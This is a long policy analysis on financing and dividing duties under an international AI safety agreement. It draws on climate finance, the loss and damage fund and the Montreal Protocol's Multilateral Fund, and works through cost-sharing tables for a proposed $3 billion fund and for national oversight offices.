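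Another dispute is whether relabelled aid should count as climate finance. The convention promised "new and additional" money without saying what it should be additional to, and donors take most of their direct public spending on climate from foreign-aid budgets. If a donor moves $200 million of aid from schools to flood defences, its climate finance rises by $200 million but poor countries receive nothing extra. In 2015 India's finance ministry rejected an OECD estimate that climate finance had reached $62 billion the previous year. The only firm figure the ministry could find was the $2.2 billion that specialised climate funds had paid out.

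### A larger goal and smaller pledges

At COP29 in Baku, Azerbaijan, in November 2024, developing countries wanted $1.3 trillion a year. According to CARE's *Climate Finance Shadow Report 2025* (2025), they got a target of at least $300 billion a year by 2035 and a call on "all actors" to help raise the total to $1.3 trillion. Developed countries agreed to take the lead on the $300 billion, but no one in particular is obliged to provide the remaining $1 trillion.

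The chair declared the decision adopted before India could speak. India's negotiator, Chandni Raina, then said that her delegation had asked to speak beforehand and that it opposed the adoption. She called the document an "optical illusion", but the decision stood.

Raina had a point, because the increase to $300 billion is smaller than it seems. At 2.5 percent inflation, $300 billion in 2035 will buy about what $229 billion bought in 2024. The counting rules have changed too. Under the old goal, the OECD counted only the share of development banks' lending that it could attribute to developed countries, but all of that lending counts towards the new goal. If a bank lends $50 billion and 70 percent is attributed to developed countries, the amount that counts rises from $35 billion to $50 billion without anyone paying more. Governments also left open how much of the $300 billion developed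 countries must provide themselves, and whether voluntary payments between developing countries count towards it.

Pledges have since fallen. Gabbatiss (2026), in *Climate-finance pledges fall 70% as countries meet at COP31*, found that developed countries had pledged $11.7 billion a year in public money for the next few years, down from about $40 billion. Most earlier pledges had expired in 2025, and only five countries had made new multi-year ones. Britain was the only major donor among them. Germany, France and Japan may still announce theirs, and donors can pay without pledging first, so actual payments may fall by less than 70 percent. But aid from major donors also fell 23 percent in 2025, according to OECD figures cited in *UN climate fund promises $20 million for Nepal flood recovery* (Arasu, 2026).

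### A fund without liability

Developing countries also wanted help with harm that had not been prevented, such as homes lost to floods. Rich countries feared that paying for this harm, known as loss and damage, would amount to admitting a debt. In Paris in 2015, they accepted an article on loss and damage only alongside a decision stating that it gave no basis for liability or compensation. Governments agreed at COP27 in 2022 to create a fund, and when they set its terms a year later, they said it was based on cooperation and again ruled out liability. They urged developed countries to pay and encouraged others to do so voluntarily, but they did not set amounts or a formula for each country's share.

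Countries pledged about $661 million when the fund opened for contributions in 2023, but only about $144 million over the next two years (Climate Funds Update, 2026). The table traces the money from request to payment. Its figures are for 2026 and come from *Starved for Resources* (ActionAid USA, 2026) and *From plans to action* (Arasu, Loss and Damage Collaboration, 2026).

| Stage | Amount |
|---|---|
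| Requests from developing countries | $2.8 billion |
| Pledges by 13 May | $822 million |
| Pledges under signed agreements by 13 May | $592 million |
| Money paid into the fund by 13 May | $456 million |
| Money provisionally set aside for Nepal in October | $20 million |
| Money paid to affected communities by mid-July | 0 |

Nepal's $20 million followed a flood in August that killed more than 1,400 people there and in China. It would cover 0.4 percent of the $4.7 billion Nepal's government says it needs and still requires final approval, according to CNA's *UN climate disaster fund moves to provide US$20 million in aid* (2026). The fund's board had planned to consider its first four regular requests, from Jamaica, Côte d'Ivoire, Nigeria and Haiti, in July, but it postponed them and will consider a first package on 15 to 18 December.

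The fund had $474 million available in July, according to *Loss & Damage Fund* (Palmuu, 2026), so lack of money does not explain all of the delay. The World Bank, which hosts the fund and holds its money, disagrees with the board about how to check that recipients meet standards equivalent to its own. *Loss and Damage Fund Board Meeting Reveals Friction Over World Bank Role* (Hong, 2026) reports that a related dispute over who should sign agreements delayed even a small programme to help countries prepare requests.

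Donors have continued to resist any wording that sounds like an obligation. At the July meeting, developed countries opposed a text "urging" new contributions and preferred "encouraging", though the 2023 decision had used "urge". They lost that argument but did better at COP31 in November. *Loss and damage negotiations expose continuing divide over finance* (Hong, 2026) reports that the final text no longer mentioned the importance of adequate and predictable resources. Both accounts, like Palmuu's, come from the Third World Network and reflect its sympathies.

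The United States and others would probably have refused to create the fund if it had not excluded liability. But excluding liability did not require making contributions voluntary, because states can agree on a fixed scale of payments without admitting fault, as they had done for the ozone layer three decades earlier.

### How the ozone treaty paid for compliance

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators and spray cans, damage the ozone layer that shields the earth from ultraviolet radiation. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to cut their use of CFCs and several related chemicals, and they later agreed to phase them out completely. Developed countries had to stop using CFCs by 1996, apart from a few essential uses.

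Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year could delay each of the original steps by ten years. Under the later timetable, they had until 2010 to give up CFCs. By then, companies in richer countries had developed and tested alternatives, so developing countries avoided much of the cost of experimenting.

China and India were not satisfied with a delay and stayed out at first. Hundreds of millions of their people would soon want refrigerators, and making those with CFCs could have undone much of what other countries achieved. In London in 1990, governments therefore created the Multilateral Fund, with $160 million for its first three years and up to $80 million more if China and India joined. Both had joined by 1992.

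The fund pays "agreed incremental costs", meaning the extra cost of complying with the treaty. Suppose a refrigerator factory needs $800,000 of new equipment and will pay $150,000 more for coolant during the changeover, but will save $50,000 on maintenance. Its incremental cost is $900,000. If the factory also wants to double its output, it has to pay for the expansion itself. The fund doesn't cover the share held by foreign owners from developed countries, so if they own 30 percent of the factory, it would receive $630,000.

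Developed countries contribute according to the UN's scale of assessments, with adjustments, and renegotiate the total every three years. For 2024 to 2026 it is $965 million. Developed and developing countries have seven seats each on the committee that approves projects, and any decision put to a vote needs a majority of each group. The parties acknowledged in the treaty that developing countries' ability to comply depends on this support. If the money stopped, developing countries could report that they were unable to comply, and the other parties would have to consider the matter before taking any action against them. Donors therefore knew that if they underpaid, they would get less of the protection they wanted.

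The treaty used trade rules to deal with countries that stayed out. Members had to stop buying CFCs from non-members. Later they also had to stop selling CFCs to them and importing products from them that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. A non-member that met the treaty's limits could apply for an exemption. Manufacturers could not escape the rules by moving to a non-member country, because they would have lost their export markets. As more countries joined, staying out became more expensive. Barrett found that members also had their own reasons to enforce the ban.

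These provisions worked under unusually good conditions. A small number of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the American company DuPont made about a quarter. Substitutes proved cheaper than industry had predicted, and some electronics manufacturers saved money by switching to other cleaning methods. DuPont could sell the replacements, so the phase-out did not threaten its whole business. In the late 1980s, the American government estimated that the treaty would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it about $3.6 trillion in long-term benefits, mainly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. With benefits that large, the United States would have gained from cutting CFCs even if no other country had cut them.

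The treaty's design still deserves some of the credit. Because the ban was certain, companies had a reason to invest in substitutes, and the fund brought in countries that had much less to gain. Every UN member has joined, and the parties have phased out about 99 percent of the chemicals the original treaty was meant to control. Scientists can also check compliance by sampling the air. In 2018 they reported an unexpected rise in emissions of one CFC. They later traced the rise largely to eastern China, and the emissions then fell.

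### What an AI fund could copy

An AI fund would resemble the ozone fund most closely if it paid for a few specific tasks. A country that sets up an AI incident office must hire and train staff and buy secure equipment, and a committee could agree on these costs much as the ozone committee does for a factory. Donors would also gain directly, since basic monitoring is a weakest-link good. Frontier AI has few producers, and its chips pass through even fewer companies, so members could use trade rules like those in Belfield's proposal. A grace period would suit reporting duties, but giving one to a developer already training frontier systems would be dangerous.

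The comparison fails for limits on compute. A refrigerator with a new coolant still keeps food cold, but a state that gave up AI systems under a cap would have no equivalent replacement. No committee could price that incremental cost, and no fund of this size could cover it. No one can detect a secret training run by sampling the air. Trade rules would also be weak against the United States, because its companies design most of the chips that other members would be withholding.

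A broader fund, such as the one under discussion at the UN, could end up resembling climate finance. There is no obvious point at which a donor has paid enough for electricity, connectivity and skills, and governments could easily relabel existing aid for them as support for AI. Contributions in kind would bring back the problem of counting support at face value. Suppose a company donates computing credits with a list price of $10 million. Supplying them in full would cost it $3 million, but recipients use only half before the credits expire. The company could report $10 million for a gift that cost it $1.5 million. Before anyone makes a pledge, the parties should therefore agree to count such gifts at cost, and only once recipients use them. Climate donors have successfully resisted mandatory reporting of grant equivalents, and AI donors would have the same reason to resist once their reported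 totals depended on generous counting.

Willing donors may be the hardest condition to reproduce. The United States pushed for the ozone treaty but opposed a new fund until shortly before the London meeting. It gave way partly because China and India would otherwise have stayed out, and the agreement stated that the fund set no precedent for other environmental problems. An agreement on an AI fund could include a similar assurance and limit the fund to testing and incident reporting. But most recipient countries lack the leverage that China and India had, so the United States could refuse more easily.

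## Does the choice of principle change who pays?

The United States has the largest economy at market exchange rates, most of the world's AI compute, and the AI companies with the highest revenue. Negotiators might therefore expect it to pay the most under any principle and see no need to choose one. One way to test this is to divide a real sum under each principle. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, Guterres called for a global fund with a $3 billion target to build AI capacity in developing countries, according to Digital Watch's *Keynote-António Guterres* (2026).

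### Five ways to split $3 billion

An allocation key is a measure for splitting a bill. Of the five keys compared here, the UN scale of assessments and national income represent the capability principle, AI compute represents responsibility, and AI company revenue represents benefit. The fifth key, population, would charge the same amount for every person and represents none of the three principles.

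The UN scale divides the organisation's regular budget among its members. It starts from national income, averaged over three and six years, with a deduction for heavy foreign debt. Countries whose income per person is below the world average then get a discount equal to 80 percent of the percentage gap. Suppose a country earns $500 billion in total and $3,000 per person, and the world average is $12,000. It is 75 percent below the average, so its discount is 60 percent and only $200 billion of its income counts. The UN General Assembly's *Scale of assessments for the apportionment of the expenses* (2024) limits each member's share to between 0.001 and 22 percent of the budget, and caps the share of each of the least developed countries, a UN list of poor states, at 0.01 percent.

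The Daily Star's *China on track to reach high-income status in one to two years* gives China's national income for 2025 as $19.2 trillion. World income was about $117 trillion, so China's share is 16.4 percent and it would pay 0.164 × $3 billion, or $492 million. The other income and population shares are rounded estimates for 2025.

The compute shares for the United States and China are Epoch AI's estimates of where chips have gone since 2022. The *Compute Forecast* from Europe 2031, a project that models Europe's AI future, puts Europe's current share at roughly 5 percent, a figure that includes some countries outside the EU.

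The asset manager Evli, in *Do Chinese AI models threaten Anthropic*, cites annualised revenue of $65 billion for Anthropic in July 2026 and $40 billion for OpenAI in August. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10 percent as much as those two combined, or $10.5 billion. With an assumed $1 billion for the French developer Mistral, the total is $116.5 billion, of which the two American companies earn 90 percent.

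The table shows each payment in millions of dollars, with the share of the world total in brackets. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) is the Gulf state, and Malawi is the low-income African country.

| | UN scale | National income | AI compute | AI revenue | Population |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 660 (22.0%) | 780 (26%) | 2,160 (72%) | 2,700 (90%) | 126 (4.2%) |
| China | 600 (20.0%) | 492 (16.4%) | 300 (10%) | 270 (9%) | 516 (17.2%) |
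| European Union | 667 (22.2%) | 540 (18%) | 150 (5%) | 30 (1%) | 165 (5.5%) |
| India | 33 (1.1%) | 105 (3.5%) | in "all others" | near 0 | 534 (17.8%) |
| UAE | 17 (0.6%) | 15 (0.5%) | in "all others" | near 0 | 4 (0.14%) |
| Malawi | 0.09 (0.003%) | 0.3 (0.01%) | near 0 | near 0 | 8 (0.27%) |
| All others | 1,023 (34.1%) | 1,068 (35.6%) | 390 (13%) | near 0 | 1,647 (54.9%) |

Among individual states, the United States would pay the most under the four keys that represent a principle. But on the UN scale, the 27 EU members together would pay slightly more than the United States, which would pay only $60 million more than China. The ranking also depends on using market exchange rates. If national income is adjusted for price differences, as in the Greenhouse Development Rights formula, China's share is about 20 percent and the American share about 15 percent.

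Ranking first is a poor guide to how much a country owes, however. Moving from the UN scale to the revenue key quadruples the American bill and cuts the EU's from $667 million to $30 million. India would owe 16 times as much by population as on the UN scale. Malawi would owe $8 million by population instead of $90,000, because each Malawian would be charged the same 37 cents as each American. China's bill varies least, from $270 million to $600 million.

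For the largest payers, the two capability keys give broadly similar results to each other, as do the compute and revenue keys. The main choice is therefore between charging states according to what they can afford and according to their part in AI.

### Who would argue for which key

Dividing costs by population would be cheapest for the United States, but it is hard to defend charging each Malawian as much as each American. If the United States agreed to pay at all, it would probably prefer the UN scale, where the 22 percent ceiling saves it $120 million compared with paying according to its share of world income.

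China and the EU would pay far less if the charge were based on compute or revenue than under the UN scale, so both have a financial reason to support the responsibility principle. China has already resisted the UN scale at the World Health Organization, which uses it to set members' dues. Health Policy Watch's *China’s 2026 WHO Fee Could Match US Levels Today* reports that Beijing objected to an increase that would have raised its dues above the $130 million the United States owed for 2025.

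India would have good reason to support the UN scale, because the low-income discount cuts its share of the bill to about a third of its share of world income. A compute key might cost India less now, but its bill would rise as it built data centres. Europe 2031 lists announced projects of 5 gigawatts each in India and the UAE, and forecasts world capacity of about 370 gigawatts by 2031. If both countries completed those projects, each would have at least 1.4 percent of the total and owe about $40 million, which is more than double the UAE's bill on the UN scale.

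The UN's peacekeeping budget is a possible model for a compromise. The permanent members of the Security Council pay a surcharge, which raises the American share to about 26 percent and the Chinese share to about 24 percent, according to the United Nations' *Effective rates of assessment for peacekeeping operations*. A similar surcharge on frontier states would still base shares on ability to pay, but would charge more to the states that create the risk. At those rates, the United States would owe about $785 million and China about $714 million.

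### What each measure leaves out

National income doesn't measure AI activity, and its value in dollars changes with exchange rates. At the current exchange rate, used in another estimate in The Daily Star, China's 2025 income would be $20.4 trillion instead of $19.2 trillion, which would add about $30 million to its bill. Exchange rates also affect the UN scale, though averaging over several years reduces the effect. The UN scale also ignores inequality within countries.

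Estimates of a country's share of compute depend on what analysts count. 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, puts China's share of the world total at about 18 percent by number of chips but about 10 percent by performance. Europe 2031, using data on who owns the chips, puts it at 11.5 percent by electrical power and about 5 percent by performance. China's bill could therefore range from $150 million to $540 million. The American share is also rising, and reached 78 percent of new compute in the first half of 2026. At that share, the American bill would be $2.34 billion.

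A chip's location doesn't show who uses it either. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), customers can use many of these machines remotely through cloud services. If an American company trained a model in Abu Dhabi, a key based on location would charge the UAE and one based on headquarters would charge the United States. Counts by headquarters and by location can differ widely. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, link Swiss-headquartered companies to nine positions in the AI supply chain but find only one on Swiss territory. For Vietnam, they find one position by headquarters and four by territory. They add that neither kind of link proves government control.

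Revenue is even harder to compare. When customers buy a model through a cloud platform, Anthropic records the full price, while OpenAI records only the part it receives, according to Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number*. If a customer pays $100 and the platform keeps $30, Anthropic reports $100 and OpenAI reports $70. The same article cites an estimate of $175 billion a year for all generative AI as of June 2026, so the companies in the table account for only about two thirds of the total. Much of the rest probably goes to American firms such as Google and Microsoft. Adding Microsoft's income would risk counting some money twice, because OpenAI pays Microsoft 20 percent of its revenue, according to The Decoder's *AI startup revenue hits $80 billion*.

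A revenue key would also undercount models that are cheap or free. Evli cites figures showing that Chinese models' market share on OpenRouter, a service that connects software developers to many models, rose from around 20 percent in June 2025 to 48 percent a year later. The makers of these models would pay very little because their revenue is still small.

Population leaves out both wealth and risk. It is probably best used to decide who should receive money from the fund, since a country with more people needs more training and equipment.

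### Where China belongs

China hosts frontier developers but also presents itself as part of the Global South. In UN budget negotiations, it joins developing countries in the Group of 77 and China, a bloc for which Iraq spoke in the talks described in IISD's *UN's USD 3.45 Billion Budget for 2026 Reflects Deep Cuts*. *China AI summit hears Global South needs equal access* (Chen, July 2026) reported that Beijing was courting the Global South with AI training and infrastructure while seeking more influence over governance. China has some grounds for identifying with the Global South, because its income per person is only about a sixth of the American level. Human Progress' *China Nearly Enters the World Bank's High Income Group*, quoting Our World in Data, adds that China leads in several technologies but produces far less per hour worked than high-income countries.

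An AI agreement could classify China by a list, by a numerical threshold or by its own declaration. If negotiators copied the climate convention's lists, which have barely changed since 1992, China would count as a developing country with lighter duties. A new list could name it as a frontier state, but China would have to agree and could demand concessions in return. Lists also produce odd results for other countries. Bangladesh's economy is more than four times the size of Sri Lanka's, yet Bangladesh pays 0.010 percent of the UN budget and Sri Lanka 0.038 percent, because only Bangladesh benefits from the cap for least developed countries.

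An income threshold would update automatically, because the World Bank moves countries between income groups each July. Our World in Data's *World Bank income groups* (2026) puts the current high-income line at $14,375 per person. Figures from Human Progress, The Daily Star and South China Morning Post's *China has yet to join the ‘rich country’ club* show that China has come close to the high-income line several times.

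| Income in | China, per person | High-income line | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $12,551 | $12,695 | $144 |
| 2023 | $12,597 | $13,845 | $1,248 |
| 2024 | $13,660 | $13,935 | $275 |
| 2025 | $14,230 | $14,375 | $145 |

China would therefore escape any duty reserved for high-income countries, by a margin of 1 percent. The Daily Star's estimate for 2025, at current exchange rates, was $14,503, which is above the line, but the World Bank averages exchange rates over three years. Revised statistics can also move a country into a different income group. According to the World Bank's *Who moves up and why?* (2026), Jordan moved up after officials found that its economy was nearly 10 percent larger than they had thought, and Togo did so mainly because a census lowered its estimated population by 11.7 percent. Our World in Data's *How does the World Bank classify countries by income?*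 notes that living standards don't change meaningfully at the line. A sliding scale like the UN's discount would avoid a sudden jump in what a country owes.

More importantly, raising China's average income by another $145 would not make a Chinese model more dangerous. A threshold for safety duties based on training compute or a system's capabilities would immediately cover both China and the United States, unless negotiators set it very high.

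Under self-declaration, China would almost certainly call itself a developing country, and so would any other state that could save money by doing so. The World Trade Organization lets members choose this status, and China has claimed it since joining in 2001. In September 2025 China announced that it would not seek the special treatment that comes with the status in current or future trade negotiations, but it kept the status. An AI agreement could likewise let China choose its own label without changing its payments or safety duties.

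### Why shares of money do not settle shares of restraint

Even if governments agreed on contributions, they couldn't use the same percentages to divide limits on compute, because UN rates reflect what each state can afford to pay, not what it would give up strategically. Suppose the United States, which holds 72 percent of the world's AI compute, and China, which holds 10 percent, agreed to give up a tenth of the world total between them. If they split the cut according to their UN rates, which are almost equal, the United States would give up 5.2 points, or 7 percent of its compute, while China would give up 4.8 points, or nearly half. If they split it in proportion to compute, each would lose about 12 percent, and the American lead would remain about seven to one.

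If China paid $100 million less into the fund, Germany and Japan could cover the shortfall, but they could not make up for a training run that China refused to stop. The EU could pay its full $667 million and still contribute almost nothing to restraint, because its companies train few frontier systems.

Late payment is also easier to correct than late restraint. UN members owed the organisation about $1.586 billion in December 2025, according to Associated Press of Pakistan's *UN chief warns unpaid dues near $1.6 billion, as budget cuts deepen*. The arrears have harmed the organisation's work, but members can still pay them. If a government started a promised pause a year late, its developers might already have built the system the pause was meant to delay, and other countries could not recover the lost time.

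States can't trade frontier training runs the way they trade tonnes of carbon, and a government may think that no payment makes up for losing a military lead. It might also spend the compensation on chips to use if the agreement collapsed. The United States could cover the entire $3 billion with less than 3 percent of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined annual revenue, so China would learn very little from an offer to pay about whether the United States was willing to slow down.

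## Should safety duties be the same for every state?

Safety duties are harder than payments to shift from one state to another. Germany can cover a payment that Malawi misses, but it cannot inspect Malawi's data centres or record incidents there.

A uniform duty falls hardest on the states that did least to create the danger and have the least money. But exempting those states could leave everyone exposed. Suppose thieves copy a frontier model from a developer in California and run it on rented servers in a country exempt from AI rules because it is poor. Running a model takes far less compute than training one, so this could happen even in a country with no AI industry. If its government has no duty to investigate or warn anyone, the thieves can work there undisturbed.

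### Grading by level of development

The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) includes both concerns. The Conference is an international organisation based in Beijing, and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the work. They warn of a "barrel effect", in which a regulatory gap in one country grows into a danger for all. The name comes from a barrel that holds only as much water as its shortest plank allows, the same idea as a weakest-link good.

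They nevertheless propose that a country's responsibilities should depend on its level of development, its technological capacity and its "governance foundation", which presumably means its existing laws and institutions. They base this on the climate convention's principle of common but differentiated responsibilities and on the World Trade Organization's special treatment of developing members, such as longer deadlines. They complain that developing countries carry heavy compliance burdens and have little influence on the rules.

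The three criteria can conflict, as they do for China, which has a middling income but leading technology. The proposal has no tiers, thresholds or weights, so China's government could not use it to work out its obligations.

The proposal also makes leading developers responsible for assessing and governing the risks of frontier models, and gives affected parties a right to supervise. If this responsibility takes precedence over the three criteria, a Chinese developer would have the same duties as an American one. If not, China could ask for lighter duties because of its income. Any agreement based on the proposal would have to state which takes precedence.

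Other recommendations would close gaps between states without exempting any of them. The experts want countries to build shared testing tools and recognise one another's test results, so that a state with few specialists could rely on tests done elsewhere. They also want an emergency mechanism that could suspend hazardous research.

### Grading by what a system can do

Daniel Stauffacher of the ICT4Peace Foundation in Geneva would attach the strictest duties to AI systems and ignore the nationality of their developers. Stauffacher (2026), in *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, proposes three layers of rules:

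- A binding core would cover only two dangers: that people lose control of the most advanced systems, and that someone uses such systems to cause biological, cyber or military harm.
- Voluntary cooperation would cover testing methods, model documentation and a common format for incident reports.
- Each state would decide everything else, including its rules on content, data and industry.

The core would apply to systems that are trained with at least 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ operations and show capabilities well beyond the previous state of the art. The lower figure is ten times the EU AI Act's threshold for presuming that a model poses systemic risk. Stauffacher argues that rivals could accept such a rule because it would treat American, Chinese, European and open models alike.

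The precedent is in banking, where governments agreed after the 2008 financial crisis on extra requirements for banks whose failure would endanger the world's financial system. They left most other banking rules to each country. Regulators identify these banks using both numerical measures and judgement. Each country writes the requirements into its own law without a treaty, which might suit the US government better than the binding instrument that Stauffacher wants.

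The banking rules in this comparison also treated banks differently depending on where they were based. Regulators required these banks to hold more debt and capital that could absorb losses, but gave those based in emerging economies, including China's largest, six extra years to comply. A similar delay for a Chinese frontier developer would defeat the purpose of the AI rule.

The proposed threshold has two weaknesses. Stauffacher acknowledges the first, which is that better methods let developers do more with less compute. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by two thirds each year, a model that takes 3 × 10²⁶ operations in 2026 would take about 3 × 10²⁵ in 2028, and a threshold of 10²⁶ would no longer cover it. Stauffacher therefore wants the UN's scientific panel to review the threshold regularly.

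The other weakness is the requirement that a system surpass the previous state of the art. The first developer to build a model that can help design a biological weapon would meet it, but a second developer with an equally dangerous model a year later might not. Someone who strips the safeguards from an open-weight model uses almost no compute and does not advance the state of the art. It would be safer to let either compute or capability trigger the duties, and to measure capability against a fixed level of danger.

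Stauffacher doubts that most countries would accept a binding core unless the same deal gave them access to AI. The proposals for providing it are help with adapting open models to local languages and needs, shared regional computing centres, and public money for fully open models such as Switzerland's Apertus. Stauffacher wants access to be "real, funded, and early" because many people in the Global South think the nuclear powers failed to deliver the peaceful technology they promised.

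Because incident reporting would be voluntary, a country with no frontier developer would have almost no binding duties. That is fair to the country but leaves the gap that the thieves in the example could exploit.

### The Finnish–Norwegian call and the Paris Call

Governments have been vaguer than either group of experts. On 21 September 2026, the leaders of Finland and Norway published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The published list has signatories from 20 countries, including Kenya, South Africa and Singapore, as well as the president of the European Commission. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives the number of countries as 21, perhaps because Finland's president and prime minister both signed.

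The call divides its requests by type of actor:

- Companies should adopt safety protocols that include mandatory testing before release and access for independent evaluators.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that every region has access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN members should explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses agreed capability thresholds.

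Kenya and Germany would have the same duties. The request for access to evaluation takes account of their unequal means but doesn't specify who would pay. The thresholds would trigger a meeting but would not increase the duties of the state where the system was built. According to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*, Finland's minister Lulu Ranne said the Bridgetown summit in November had heeded the call.

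France released the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026) on 9 November. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), a version of the same text, names nine states and nine companies. The *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) lists six states and ten companies and says the declaration remains open to new endorsements. Neither list includes the United States, China, Google or Meta.

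The Paris Call assigns responsibility to actors "based on their role in this ecosystem". Developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to have ways to shut models down, even during training and internal use. Policy makers acknowledge that the law must make clear who is accountable for large-scale damage, including cross-border damage, and they promise safe channels for whistleblowers.

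This separates companies from governments but treats all governments the same. Britain and Sierra Leone both signed, so both have the duties of policy makers, although Britain has one of the world's best-funded AI testing institutes and Sierra Leone is among the poorest countries. But the safety standards may be ones that national authorities have "established or recognized", so Sierra Leone's government could adopt British standards instead of writing its own.

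### When safety is everyone's job

The Paris Call opens by describing AI safety as a common and collective responsibility. Blomquist and colleagues see a danger in this language. The moral argument for leading developers and their host states to act is clear when people regard safety as their job, but if it becomes a good that the whole world must provide, each of them can shift responsibility to everyone else. After a disaster, a developer could blame weak international standards, its government could blame the states that never agreed to them, and both would be partly right.

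People can have different duties toward a common good. Everybody in a town benefits from fire prevention, and everybody should report smoke, but the owner of a fireworks factory has to install sprinklers. Blomquist and colleagues similarly argue that the remedy should fit the problem. It wastes time to negotiate a treaty about a safety measure that one company can carry out by itself, or to pressure individual companies about a measure that needs several countries.

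They also suggest starting with national and regional rules and building international ones on top, so that it stays clear who is responsible at each level. Nuclear safety rules developed this way. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the United States tightened its own rules, which later influenced international standards. But governments did not adopt the Convention on Nuclear Safety until 1994, eight years after the much worse accident at Chernobyl. Starting with national rules is a good way to keep developers accountable, but a similar wait for international ones would be far too long for AI.

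The Paris Call only partly meets this test. It names duties for developers, but developers promise to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and nobody has the job of deciding when that is. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks teeth.

### A minimum that every state can meet

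A better arrangement would give every state a small set of duties and give much heavier ones to anybody who builds frontier systems. The universal duties should include only what nobody else can do on a state's territory. For example, every government could name an office that answers at any hour when another country warns that a stolen model is running on local servers.

Even a modest minimum standard can fail without money. The World Health Organization's International Health Regulations, revised in 2005, gave every country until 2012 to build the same basic ability to detect and report outbreaks. The regulations called for countries to help one another but set no amounts. By late 2014, when Ebola was spreading through Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone, only about a third of countries had reported meeting the standard.

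Grace periods can help, as the ozone treaty's ten-year delay did, but they can also become permanent. The WTO's poorest members originally had until 2006 to apply its rules on patents and copyright, but several extensions have moved the deadline to 2034.

The WTO's Trade Facilitation Agreement, in force since 2017, handles delay better by linking it to aid. Each developing country sorts the agreement's customs rules into those it will apply at once, those it will apply later, and those it will apply later and only with outside help, then announces its own dates. An AI agreement could use this method, with a final date that countries could not keep postponing, for incident reporting but not for frontier safety.

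Applied to the main safety duties, this approach might look as follows.

| Duty | Who has it | Permitted delay | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test frontier models and protect them from theft | Any developer above the threshold, supervised by its home state | None | The developer |
| Admit inspectors to data centres | Any state that hosts frontier training | None | The host state |
| Respond to warnings about stolen models | Every state | None, but with foreign experts on call | A common fund, for poor states |
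| Record and report serious incidents | Every state | Until staff have training, up to a final date | A common fund, for poor states |

China and the United States would have every duty in the table. Malawi would have only the last two, but would acquire the others if a company began training frontier models there. A state's poverty would affect who pays and how soon reporting starts, but would not exempt the state from the minimum.

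### What oversight costs a state

Britain's spending illustrates the high end of the cost. In October 2026 the government announced an additional £120 million ($161 million) for its AI Security Institute, which tests the most powerful models before release, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. This is about 0.004 percent of Britain's yearly output, but it would be about 1.4 percent of Malawi's national income. Canada set up a much smaller institute in 2024 with 50 million Canadian dollars over five years, or roughly $7 million a year.

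Most states need far less spending than Britain. The table gives yearly costs for three kinds of office. The staff numbers and prices are assumptions, chosen to give totals of the same order of magnitude as the published budgets.

| | Incident office in a poor country | Regional evaluation institute | Institute that tests frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 8 at $40,000 | 40 at $150,000 | 200 at $250,000 |
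| Total pay | $0.32 million | $6 million | $50 million |
| Computing and access to models | $0.08 million | $3 million | $40 million |
| Secure premises and equipment | $0.3 million | $1 million | $10 million |
| Total per year | $0.7 million | $10 million | $100 million |

On these assumptions, incident offices in 100 countries would cost $70 million a year and ten regional institutes another $100 million. The total of $170 million is close to what Britain added to a single institute in one budget. Even if the true cost were three times higher, at $510 million a year, the $3 billion fund Guterres proposed could cover it for almost six years. The expense is therefore a weak reason to exempt poor countries from basic monitoring, but others have good reason to pay for it, because even the smallest office would take a larger share of Malawi's income than the £120 million takes of Britain's.

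Funding only equipment would achieve little. Stauffacher points out that donated hardware is useless without electricity, connections and engineers, and that higher salaries abroad draw skilled people away from developing countries. A fund would have to support salaries for many years, and some countries might do better to share a regional office than to compete for the same few specialists.

Oversight is also only part of what AI risk costs a government. Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026) puts the British announcement at about £600 million, with the largest part for defence against biological threats, including £100 million for a laboratory and £65 million for countermeasures. OpenAI and Anthropic offered the biological programme up to £200 million in credits for using their models. A testing institute should not depend on such gifts, since a company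 could withdraw them after an unwelcome finding. The law should require developers to give evaluators the access they need.

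## Who gives up what under limits on compute

States can share the cost of inspectors and incident offices, but under a limit on compute they lose the chance to build something. Climate policy offers several rules for dividing a fixed amount of permitted emissions, which is a related problem.

### Rules for dividing a carbon budget

In a hypothetical world of two countries, R is rich, has 10 million people and emits 90 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. P is poor, has 30 million people and emits 30 million. They agree to cut the total from 120 million tonnes to 80 million. The table gives each country's allowance in millions of tonnes.

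| Rule | R | P | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions today | 90 | 30 | |
| Grandfathering | 60 | 20 | None |
| Equal shares per person | 20 | 60 | None |
| Contraction and convergence, halfway | 55 | 45 | None |
| Equal shares, then trade | 50 | 30 | R pays P $1.5 billion |
| Subsistence emissions first | 50 | 30 | None |

Under grandfathering, both countries cut by a third. Equal shares would allow each person two tonnes, so R would have to cut by 78 percent, while P could double its emissions. Contraction and convergence, which the Global Commons Institute began promoting in the 1990s, moves gradually from grandfathering to equal shares. The world total shrinks each year, and the two countries' allowances per person move towards the same figure. Halfway through, P's allowance has risen by half.

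Any of these rules can include tradable permits. Under equal shares, P has 30 million more permits than it needs. If R buys them at $50 each, the world still emits 80 million tonnes, but R makes a smaller cut and P earns $1.5 billion. Under grandfathering, P would have no permits to spare, so who pays whom depends largely on the initial allocation.

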